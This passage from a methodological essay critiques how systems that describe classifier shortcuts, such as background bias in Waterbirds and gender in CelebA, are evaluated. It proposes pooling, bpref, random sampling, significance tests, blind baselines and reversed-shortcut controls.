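A system that finds the words without data or weights comes impressively close to the others, though the retraining still needs the training images. But the table is little help in judging which system gives the best descriptions. On CelebA, the four systems differ by at most 2.1 points, or about four of the 180 blond men. Once a system has named the listed shortcut, the score mostly measures how well CLIP sorts the images and how well the training goes.

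UNBOX's findings on ImageNet add nothing to its score on the retraining test. For one network, pictures of water, waves or sea animals activated the class "snorkel" with little need for a snorkel in the picture. For another, scenes of people typing activated "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. Carnemolla and colleagues support these findings with example pictures and maps of the image regions that influenced the answer. But there are no labelled groups of, for example, snorkels away from water, so there is no worst-group accuracy to improve.

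Another score in the same paper, which compares the words UNBOX returns for an ImageNet class with the class name, has a similar problem. If a classifier recognises space bars by the presence of people typing, a faithful description will be further from the class name than an unfaithful one would be. Carnemolla and colleagues make this point and suggest that low similarity may reflect a biased model. It could also reflect a bad description, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

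### Leaving out what nobody has judged

Researchers who evaluate search engines have dealt with incomplete answer keys for decades, because nobody can read every document in a large collection to decide which ones are relevant to a query. Their standard method is pooling. They run the same query on several search engines, combine the top results from each into one pool, and have people judge every document in it. They traditionally treat documents outside the pool as irrelevant.

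Pooling would also work for failure descriptions. Several systems would examine the same classifier, and the organisers would merge duplicates such as "forest" and "woods". They would then test every remaining description without knowing which system produced it. This would have settled whether "flight" and "kite" are valid on Waterbirds, and every later evaluation could have used the answer. But the judgements would apply only to that exact classifier. For example, images of firemen beside a peafowl nearly always fooled one of the ImageNet classifiers described earlier and hardly ever fooled another.

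A pool also favours the systems that contributed to it. If a new system finds a shortcut that none of the older ones named, the finding is outside the pool and counts as false, which is the original problem again on a smaller scale. In 2004, Buckley and Voorhees proposed a score called bpref that ignores unjudged documents. For descriptions, it would be

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1 - \frac{n_r}{\min(R, N)}\right),$$

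where $R$ is the number of descriptions judged correct, $N$ is the number judged false, and $n_r$ is how many of the false ones the system ranks above correct description $r$, counted up to a maximum of $\min(R, N)$. A correct description that the system never returned adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose a ranking lists six keywords in this order: "forest" (correct), "flight" (unjudged), "species" (false), "lake" (correct), "kite" (unjudged) and "bird" (false). No false keyword comes before "forest", so "forest" contributes 1. One of the two false keywords comes before "lake", so "lake" contributes one half. The average of these contributions, bpref, is 0.75. Deleting "flight" and "kite" would not change it. Precision is 33% if the unjudged keywords count as false and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out.

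Evaluators can leave unjudged findings out of the score only if some descriptions have been judged false, and a reference list contains none. If they ignored everything absent from the list, only hits would remain, and any system with at least one hit would have a precision of 100%. A system could then return every word in the dictionary without lowering its precision. Evaluators therefore need a second list, of attributes that somebody tested on the classifier and found to make no difference. Papers rarely publish such negative results, although they could often do so with little extra work.

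### Testing a random sample

Testing every unlisted finding may be impractical, but a random sample is enough to estimate what share are valid. If an evaluator tests 20 and 12 are valid, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78% (by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions).

That interval is wide, but it can still correct a badly misleading score. If the system returned 100 descriptions, 10 of them hits and 90 unlisted findings, its measured precision is 10%. If 60% of the unlisted findings are valid, as estimated from the sample, its true precision is 64%. The ends of the interval give about 45% and 80%, so even the lower estimate is more than four times the measured precision.

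Telling two similar systems apart takes more tests, because halving the width of the interval requires roughly four times as many. With 48 valid findings out of 80, the interval would be about 49% to 70%. Evaluators could save effort by testing a finding only once when several systems share it.

The sample has to be random. If the evaluator tests only the 20 highest-scoring findings, the result will probably be too optimistic about the rest. Testing only the findings that sound plausible would also be a mistake. An evaluator without medical training might pass over "pneumothorax without a chest drain", which is an obvious candidate to anyone who has read about the problem.

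### Significance, replication and a counterfactual check

All of this requires a test for whether a finding is valid. UNMASK, the system for text classifiers from the opening section, has one of the more careful procedures. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests patterns, each written as short code that checks whether a text contains it. For MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, the model suggested 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

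Ravuru and Srivastava then test whether each pattern is associated with a label in one part of the data. They use Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely an association at least this strong would be if the pattern and the label were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, so a 5% threshold would let through about 26 associations by luck even if none were real. They therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the $m$ results from the smallest $p$-value to the largest and accepts those up to the last one that satisfies

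$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha,$$

which limits the expected share of false associations among those accepted. To survive, an association must also be strong enough and appear again in a separate part of the data.

The results so far describe the dataset, and the next step examines the classifier's mistakes. If "never" is associated with contradiction, this step looks at examples that contain "never" but aren't contradictions. A classifier that relies on the word should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on these than on examples without it. Patterns that pass go to the counterfactual check, the rewriting test described in the opening section. GPT-4o makes the edits, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model confirms that the meaning is unchanged. UNMASK accepts the pattern if the average drop in the classifier's probability is large enough and statistically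 significant.

The pattern with the strongest association in MNLI, with an odds ratio of 10.01, failed this last check on both classifiers. It combines a word like "always" in the first sentence with a word like "never" in the second. A pattern with a much weaker association, an overlap of more than two words between the sentences, has an odds ratio of 3.49 and passed easily, with an average drop of 15 points.

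Ravuru and Srivastava use this pattern to illustrate the difference between association and reliance, but it may not be a good example. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed the check. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the check may have had too few examples. An evaluator who sorts findings into valid and false should keep a third category for inconclusive results.

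Their results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, provide real numbers for $H$, $V$ and $F$, which are rarely available. The answer key is the eight identities that the dataset annotates, such as Muslim, Black and LGBTQ. UNMASK returned ten patterns. Six contain words for these identities and together cover six of the eight, so listed recall is 75% and measured precision is 60%. Of the other four, one concerns racism and sexism in general, and three are unrelated to the annotations (frequent use of "you", interjections, and derogatory words such as "idiot"). All ten passed the check, so true precision is 100%. In a stricter version of the check, which removes one pattern and keeps the others, interjections fell just short of significance for the classifier BERT, which lowers true precision to 90%.

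A pass shows that the classifier relies on a pattern, but not that relying on it is wrong. Removing derogatory words had the largest effect of the ten patterns, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults such as "idiot" are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so the classifier may be right to rely on them. Removing the insult may also make the comment less toxic, in which case the classifier's answer should change. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept their original label. That is a good result, but the errors could still be concentrated in a few patterns.

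Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that a rewrite can't hold everything else in the text fixed, and that they usually remove patterns that occur together all at once, so the drop is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. They add that the system can't find anything a line of code can't check, such as a writer's style.

An image version could follow the same order. The evaluator would label the attribute with captions or CLIP, use one half of the validation set for discovery and the other for replication, and then remove the attribute with an image editor. Removing the attribute is the hardest step, for the same reason that BEE's generated pictures of firemen needed so much checking. A failure description is also a claim about accuracy, so the evaluator would have to confirm that the classifier gets more images wrong when the attribute is present, as well as giving them a lower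 probability.

### Zero correct out of three

Accuracy on a small group of images can look alarming by pure chance. If a classifier gets 75% of a class right, the chance that it gets three randomly chosen images all wrong is $0.25^3$, or about 1.6%. With 20 independent keywords of three images each, the chance that at least one has an accuracy of zero is

$$1 - (1 - 0.25^3)^{20} \approx 27\%.$$

This closely matches B2T's list for waterbirds, which has 20 keywords and a class accuracy of 75.6%. Two of the keywords, "area" and "great bird", have an accuracy of exactly zero.

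The 27% is too low for B2T because its keywords come from captions of misclassified images rather than being chosen at random, so each keyword should have at least one error. A word that occurs in only one caption can reach the list only if that image is misclassified, so its accuracy is always zero. For a word that occurs in three captions, the chance that all three images are misclassified, given that at least one is, is 1 in 37. With 20 such keywords, the chance that at least one has zero accuracy rises to about 42%. Both percentages are rough because real keywords overlap. For example, "biological" and "biological species" cover many of the same images.

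Plumb and colleagues describe the same problem for systems that return images. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a system returns only the other 10%, the classifier appears to fail on all such photographs. Plumb and colleagues also note that a high error rate doesn't show whether the images have anything in common, since a random handful of misclassified images has one too.

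Both problems go away if the evaluator measures accuracy on images that weren't used to choose the keyword. The evaluator could extract keywords from half of the validation set, then find every image in the other half that fits each keyword and count how many the classifier gets right. With 20 keywords, a cautious significance threshold for each is 5% divided by 20, or 0.25%. If the classifier got all of five new images wrong, the result would fall below that threshold, because $0.25^5$ is about 0.1%.

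Confirming a less extreme failure takes far more images. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a keyword lowers accuracy from 75% to 50%, the evaluator would need about 43 images that fit it. The Waterbirds validation set has 266 waterbirds, or 133 in each half, so the keyword would have to fit nearly a third of the waterbirds in one half. "Forest" might, since half the waterbirds are on land. To test for a narrower failure, the evaluator would need new photographs or would have to hold back a larger share of CUB from training.

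## When naming the known shortcut proves little

Missing entries make a good system look worse than it is, but scoring can also wrongly credit a system with discovering a shortcut it could have named without learning anything about the classifier. This can happen in at least four ways. A language model inside the system may have been trained on text about the dataset, the class names may suggest the answer, the captions may mention backgrounds regardless of what the classifier does, or the researchers may have put the answer into the vocabulary, prompt or settings.

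### A language model that has read the papers

Papers about shortcuts often explain Waterbirds and CelebA in a sentence or two. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025), for example, describes the shortcuts in both datasets while introducing a different benchmark. The web text used to train a language model probably includes many such passages, so the model could answer from memory when asked why a classifier confuses waterbirds with landbirds.

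This is a plausible inference, not a measured effect. A model can't repeat everything it has read, and a correct answer from memory looks the same as a correct answer from evidence. One could test for recall by giving the model only the dataset's name and asking which attribute misleads classifiers. Asking the same about a dataset published after the model's training ended would show how well the model guesses without recall.

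Some systems are much more exposed than others to published accounts of the shortcut. B2T's captioning model, ClipCap, writes its sentences with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, nine months before Sagawa and colleagues posted their paper on Waterbirds. So B2T almost certainly didn't get "forest" from that paper. UNBOX is more exposed because language models write and revise its prompts. But Carnemolla and colleagues don't list the dataset's name among the inputs to these models, so a model would have to recognise Waterbirds from a prompt about a bird.

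### Class names, vocabularies and prompts

Someone who knew only the two class names in Waterbirds, "waterbird" and "landbird", would probably suggest the background within a few guesses, because the names contain the words "water" and "land". Blond hair suggests gender a little less directly, but gender is an obvious guess for any classifier of faces.

Other datasets make guessing much harder. Spawrious pairs dog breeds with places arbitrarily, so nothing about a bulldog suggests a jungle. With six kinds of place, a random guess is right one time in six for one breed, and a random guess of four different places for the four breeds is entirely right one time in 360. These odds apply only if the evaluator requires the particular place, because a guesser could still say "the background".

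A system's vocabulary can also make the answer easier to find. Kim and colleagues criticise Domino and Failure Direction for choosing the closest word from a preset vocabulary, which they say limits such systems to known biases. The criticism is fair when the vocabulary is a short list that somebody wrote with the dataset in mind. If two of 20 candidates are "land" and "water", a random pick is a hit 10% of the time. The criticism applies less to BEE's 368,170 candidate phrases for ImageNet, because hardly any of them would be right for a given class. On the resampled versions of CelebA, a list of candidates raised CUBIC's success rate by about ten percentage points.

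Kim and colleagues look for keywords without a preset vocabulary, but they use one when they label images with those keywords. Their templates for Waterbirds include "bird on a" followed by the keyword, a phrase that suits places better than species or colours.

UNBOX's prompts also narrow the search. On Waterbirds it starts from a picture of a bird, and one of its language models is told not to introduce unrelated subjects, which mostly leaves the species, action and setting to vary. If the score hasn't improved for three steps, the instructions are to "switch scenario, subject, setting, or action". This is sensible for examining any classifier, but setting is also the kind of attribute that Sagawa and colleagues built into the dataset as a shortcut. The prompt therefore makes finding the shortcut easier, though the classifier's scores still have to favour water over other settings.

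Tuning is harder to spot because it doesn't show in the output. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* chose the patch size and number of concepts for Waterbirds by checking which settings produced a concept that consisted mostly of background. It set the threshold for flagging a concept at 0.55 because concepts above that value reliably showed backgrounds. It then reused these settings on CelebA, where the flagged concepts were only slightly more correlated with gender than the rest. This would be expected if tuning on the known answer had helped on Waterbirds, but gender is also harder to capture in small image patches.

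### Captions that mention the background anyway

SPELUNKA picked out background words in Waterbirds from captions alone. Parent and colleagues designed it to find unexpected associations in models that retrieve images for a text query. In the Waterbirds test, a captioning model described each test image, a language model extracted the objects and descriptors, and a clustering step merged words with the same meaning. The frequent words included "water", "ocean", "trees" and "Forest", even though the system had no labels for birds or backgrounds and the test didn't use a classifier's errors.

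Parent and colleagues present this as recovering the known correlation between background and bird type. But the test images contain no such correlation, because half of each class is on water and half on land. The words show only that the captions mention backgrounds. If an evaluator had accepted any background word as a hit, SPELUNKA would have scored a listed recall of 100% even with no classifier to describe.

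SPELUNKA's usual procedure is more informative. It compares how often a word occurs in captions of the images that rank highest for a query with how often it occurs in all the captions. Suppose a share $p$ of the images show water, and the captioning model mentions water in a share $\alpha$ of those and, wrongly, in a share $\beta$ of the others. The expected share of captions that mention water is

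$$\beta + (\alpha - \beta)\,p,$$

so the expected difference between the top images and the full set is

$$(\alpha - \beta)(p_{\text{top}} - p_{\text{all}}).$$

As an invented example, suppose $\alpha$ is 80%, $\beta$ is 10%, and water appears in 70% of the top images and 50% of all images. The captions then mention water for 59% of the top images and 45% of all images. This difference of 14 percentage points is smaller than the true 20, but in the right direction. A captioning model that mentions water too often doesn't create a difference by itself, because $\beta$ cancels out.

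This only works if the captioning model makes the same kinds of error at the same rates in both sets. A model that mentions the sea whenever it mistakes a bird for a gull would fail that condition if one set contained more gull-like birds.

Parent and colleagues also ran a test in which the captions alone couldn't give the answer. They converted a random half of the television photographs in Dollar Street, an image collection of household objects from many countries, to greyscale, then used a CLIP model to search all the television photographs for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was in greyscale. If CLIP had ignored colour, the chance of this would be about one in a million. A list of frequent caption words would also have included "black-and-white", but it couldn't have shown whether CLIP ranked greyscale photographs higher or lower.

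B2T makes a similar comparison between misclassified and correctly classified images, so a word doesn't get a high score just by being common. But even if the classifier ignored backgrounds, some background words would get slightly positive scores by chance. An evaluator should therefore require land words to score positively for waterbirds and water words for landbirds, although two coin flips would match that pattern one time in four.

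A shuffled control would measure the effect of captions. The evaluator would mark a random sample of images as "misclassified" and run the system as usual. If the system still returned "forest" with a similar score, the word would have come from the captions rather than the classifier's errors.

### How much evidence a hit provides

A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It divides the chance of a hit for the system by the chance of a hit for a blind baseline, the language model that guesses without seeing the classifier or its errors:

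$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{system})}{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{blind baseline})}.$$

Suppose the system names the listed shortcut in 95% of runs. The table shows how strongly a hit or a miss counts as evidence against three invented baselines. The last column gives the probability, after a hit, that the system finds shortcuts from the classifier instead of guessing, assuming even odds beforehand.

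| Baseline's hit rate | Ratio for a hit | Ratio for a miss | Probability after a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 | 66% |
| 5% | 19 | 0.05 | 95% |

A hit against the 90% baseline provides very little evidence. About 55 independent hits of this kind would provide as much evidence as a single hit against the 5% baseline. Reporting 95% listed recall without a baseline hides this difference.

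The baseline should get the same number of guesses as the system, and the same evaluator should judge both without knowing which is which. Three versions of the baseline would be useful: one given the real class names, one given "class A" and "class B" with a short description of the image collection, and one given the dataset's name. Comparing the first two would show how much the class names help the baseline guess, and adding the dataset's name would help show whether it is recalling the known shortcut.

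Twenty runs are enough to tell an easy dataset from a hard one. If the baseline gets no hits in 20 runs, its true rate is probably below 14%, and the ratio for the system above is then at least 6.8. Telling a rate of 5% from one of 1% would take far more runs.

Unlike listed recall, the ratio also gives more credit for specific answers. "Background" and "bamboo" both count as hits on Waterbirds, but a blind baseline would produce "background" much more often. All five captioning models that Kim and colleagues tried produced "bamboo". In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, an image-labelling model produced "bamboo" and "phyllostachys", a genus of bamboo, for patches that the method linked to landbirds. Someone who hadn't read how Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds would be unlikely to guess either word.

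But an answer can be hard to guess and still not be useful. Kim and colleagues also ran B2T on Dollar Street, where a classifier trained on ImageNet recognised 60.7% of the wardrobes and none of those whose captions mentioned a cave. A blind baseline would hardly ever output "cave", but the wardrobes weren't in caves. Kim and colleagues explain that wardrobes in poorer homes are often in dark places that resemble caves, and a reader couldn't work that out from the keyword.

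### A classifier that no longer uses the shortcut

An evaluator can keep the dataset and change the classifier instead of estimating how easy the answer is to guess. The images, class names, vocabulary and published papers are then the same in both runs, so a blind baseline should give the same answer in both.

Testing a system on a pair of classifiers, one that relies on the shortcut and one that doesn't, is much more informative than a single run. Suppose a system names the shortcut for 95% of the classifiers that rely on it and leaves it out for 90% of those that don't. It gets both right in 85.5% of pairs. A guesser that names the shortcut with probability $q$, independently each time, gets both right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%. Getting both right therefore favors the system over the guesser by a likelihood ratio of at least 3.4. If the guesser names the shortcut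 90% of the time, the ratio is 9.5, compared with 1.06 for a single hit.

Kim and colleagues compare an ordinary ERM classifier with one trained by group DRO:

| Class | Keyword | Score, ordinary | Score, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond people | man | 1.06 | absent |
| Waterbirds | bamboo forest | 3.61 | absent |
| Waterbirds | bamboo | 2.85 | absent |
| Waterbirds | forest | 2.27 | 1.97 |
| Waterbirds | woods | 2.24 | 1.88 |
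| Landbirds | beach | 2.45 | 1.15 |
| Landbirds | water | 1.51 | 0.67 |

On CelebA, the control produced the intended result. If the system had named gender because of the dataset or its captions, it should have named it both times.

The Waterbirds result is less clear, because "forest" loses only 13% of its score. Either the second classifier still relies on the background, or B2T is raising a false alarm.

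Part of the explanation may be that the score compares the kinds of images the classifier gets wrong with the kinds it gets right, regardless of how many errors there are. The validation set has 266 waterbirds, half of them on land. Suppose the ordinary classifier gets 60% right on land and 95% right on water. About 88% of its errors are then on land, compared with 39% of its correct answers, a difference of about 50 points. Now suppose the second classifier gets 90% right on land and 99% right on water. The gap in accuracy has shrunk from 35 points to 9, but 93% of the errors are on land, compared with 48% of the correct answers, still a difference of 45 points. "Forest" can therefore score high even when the problem is much smaller.

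In this example, the second classifier makes only about 14 errors on waterbirds, so chance could change the score a lot. The classifier still seems to rely somewhat on the background, and its accuracy on each of the four groups would show how much. Forests might also make any bird harder to pick out, even for a classifier that never learned to link forests with landbirds, but that wouldn't explain why "beach" and "water" still have positive scores for landbirds.

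Group DRO reduces the number of errors in the worst group, which leaves fewer captions for a word to recur in. Keywords such as "man" or "bamboo" might disappear for that reason alone. To check this, an evaluator could run B2T on a random sample of the ordinary classifier's errors, equal in number to the errors made by the classifier trained with group DRO.

### Unbiased models and shifted colours

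*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* includes a cleaner version of this control, using a classifier trained on data without the shortcut. The experiment uses Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. In the biased training set, each digit has its assigned colour 95% of the time. In the unbiased set, every combination of digit and colour is equally likely.

The researchers also vary the audit set, the held-out images on which the method looks for errors. Its colours can be paired with digits as in the biased training set, uncorrelated with the digits, or shifted to different digits. The shifted set separates what the classifier learned from what the audit images show. For example, the digit 3 is yellow in training and red in the shifted audit set. A system that only described the images would output "red", but a description of the classifier should name yellow.

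The method scores each concept by how a small correction towards the right answer changes it. For a given class, $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the increase in the share of missed images in which the concept is active. $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the decrease in that share among images wrongly placed in the class. The score is their average:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}).$$

Suppose the concept "yellow" is active in 10% of the missed 3s before the step and 80% after it, and falls from 90% to 30% in other digits that the classifier mistook for 3s. Its score is 0.65, which is above the threshold of 0.55, so the method flags it.

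These are averages over ten runs. The last two columns show how strongly concepts correlate with the colour, from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Audit set | Concepts flagged | Correlation, flagged | Correlation, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | same colours | 4.9 | 0.418 | 0.261 |
| Biased | no correlation | 5.7 | 0.399 | 0.156 |
| Biased | shifted colours | 2.7 | 0.479 | 0.140 |
| Unbiased | biased colours | 1.4 | 0.027 | 0.046 |
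| Unbiased | no correlation | 2.1 | 0.038 | 0.043 |

The flagged concepts follow colour only when the classifier is biased, even if the audit set is full of misleading colours. This is good evidence that the method responds to the classifier and not just to the images. Having the same colours in the audit set also makes the task harder, because there are fewer informative errors.

The method misses some colours. It flagged no concept for the digit 9, whose colour was grey, in any run, and none for the digit 3 in the runs with shifted colours.

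The method doesn't report a colour bias in an unbiased classifier, but it still flags one or two other concepts. The paper's conclusion that the method doesn't invent a bias when the model hasn't learned one is therefore true only of the colour bias. Someone who didn't already know which biases were real might act on those flags. Suppressing the flagged concepts lowered the unbiased classifier's worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and 75.5% with the other, although these averages vary a lot between runs. A stricter threshold of 0.7 would have removed the false alarms, since no concept in the unbiased classifiers scored higher, but it would also flag fewer concepts in biased ones.

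The researchers ran these controls only on coloured digits, with a small network. They write that Waterbirds and CelebA are available only in biased form. But anyone can make a version of Waterbirds without the bias by pasting the CUB birds onto backgrounds in different proportions.

### Changing the right answer

The same pasting procedure could reverse the shortcut. If 95% of the waterbirds in training are on land and 95% of the landbirds are on water, the classifier should do worst on waterbirds on water. A language model that repeats the published answer or reasons from the class names would output "waterbirds on land", which would be wrong.

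The scoring has to change too. If the reference list contains only "background", both the old and new answers count as correct, so the evaluator must require a description to name the combination of class and background on which the classifier fails. A blind baseline that still gives the old answer 90% of the time can then be right at most 10% of the time, and a system with a 95% hit rate would be right at least 9.5 times as often.

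Before attributing a poor result to recall, the evaluator should check that the classifier learned the reversed shortcut. It may have learned it less strongly because networks usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, where ducks and water probably occur together. The evaluator can test this by swapping the backgrounds of the test birds and counting how many of the classifier's answers change. The captioning model may also be biased towards familiar scenes, which could make the system fail even if it recalls nothing about Waterbirds.

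Replacing the shortcut avoids some of these problems. An experimenter could randomise the backgrounds and add something unrelated to birds, such as a border with a different colour for each class. This test has the opposite weakness, because a border is easy for a network to learn and easy to describe. Using both tests would help distinguish a system that can't describe the new attribute from one that keeps returning the old answer.

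CUBIC already resamples CelebA so that a different attribute is the shortcut, and B2T rarely found the new one. B2T did much better on the usual version, but its language model is too old for recall of the known shortcut to explain the difference. Testing with a reversed or replaced shortcut therefore measures how well success carries over to a new answer, regardless of what made the original easy.

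### Shortcuts from new errors

The shortcuts in SpuriVerse weren't in print before 2025. Yang and colleagues collected them from the mistakes of GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, instead of planting them. They gave the model 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then reviewed its errors and attributed 1,717 of them to shortcuts. Human reviewers kept 194 of these, correcting the suggested attribute where necessary.

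In one example, the model is shown a person with an umbrella on a sunny day and answers that it's raining, presumably because umbrellas go with rain. To test this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the umbrella and one without. An image generator made ten pictures of each, and people checked them against the descriptions. They kept the shortcut in the benchmark if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the umbrella. Of the 194 candidate shortcuts, 124 met this kind of threshold.

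With ten pictures per set, 30 points is only three pictures. If an attribute had no effect and each model got half the pictures right either way, one model would still pass the test by luck 13% of the time. At least one of three models would pass about 35% of the time if their errors were independent. Even under these unfavourable assumptions, luck would explain only about 37 of the 124 entries. Most of the list is probably sound, but more pictures per entry would make it more reliable. This wouldn't be expensive, since the 3,880 pictures in the original check cost $310.

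The human reviewers rejected the shortcut explanation for 89% of the errors that GPT-4o had attributed to shortcuts. It is easy to produce a plausible story about umbrellas or backgrounds for almost any mistake, but on new material reviewers reject most of them. On Waterbirds, the plausible story is also the published answer, so a model could name the shortcut by guessing.

SpuriVerse would need some adaptation to test description systems. Its entries concern models that answer questions, not classifiers trained on one dataset. The published questions include pictures with the shortcut but not the matching pictures without it, which a system would need for comparison. Systems that use GPT-4o would also have an advantage, because GPT-4o suggested the shortcuts.

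Shortcuts on a new list can still be guessed or memorized. Someone who sees only a question about the weather and the wrong answer "rainy" might well guess that the shortcut is an umbrella, so SpuriVerse needs a blind baseline as much as Waterbirds does. A benchmark from 2025 may also already be in the training data of language models released in 2026. Evaluators could use models trained before its publication, or repeat the procedure on new errors and keep the results private until the test is over.

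### Rediscovery as a minimum test

A defender of the usual evaluation could reply that Waterbirds is a minimum test and doesn't have to prove that a system makes discoveries. A system that can't find an obvious background shortcut is unlikely to find a subtle one.

When the blind baseline is 90%, a hit multiplies the odds in the system's favour by only 1.06, but a miss halves them. An easy dataset is therefore a reasonable way to reject systems or catch a broken implementation, but a poor way to rank the systems that pass or to show that one of them would help with a dataset nobody has studied.

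The argument also holds only if the classifier relies on the listed shortcut in the form the list gives. If group DRO has removed the shortcut, a correct description leaves it out. Sometimes a classifier relies on features that only partly overlap with the listed attribute. On CelebA, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* flags concepts including hair, lips, eye make-up and dark backgrounds. The dark-background concept has a correlation of 0.318 with gender. This method would fail a minimum test that accepted only "gender", even though suppressing the concepts it flagged made the classifier more accurate on the worst group.
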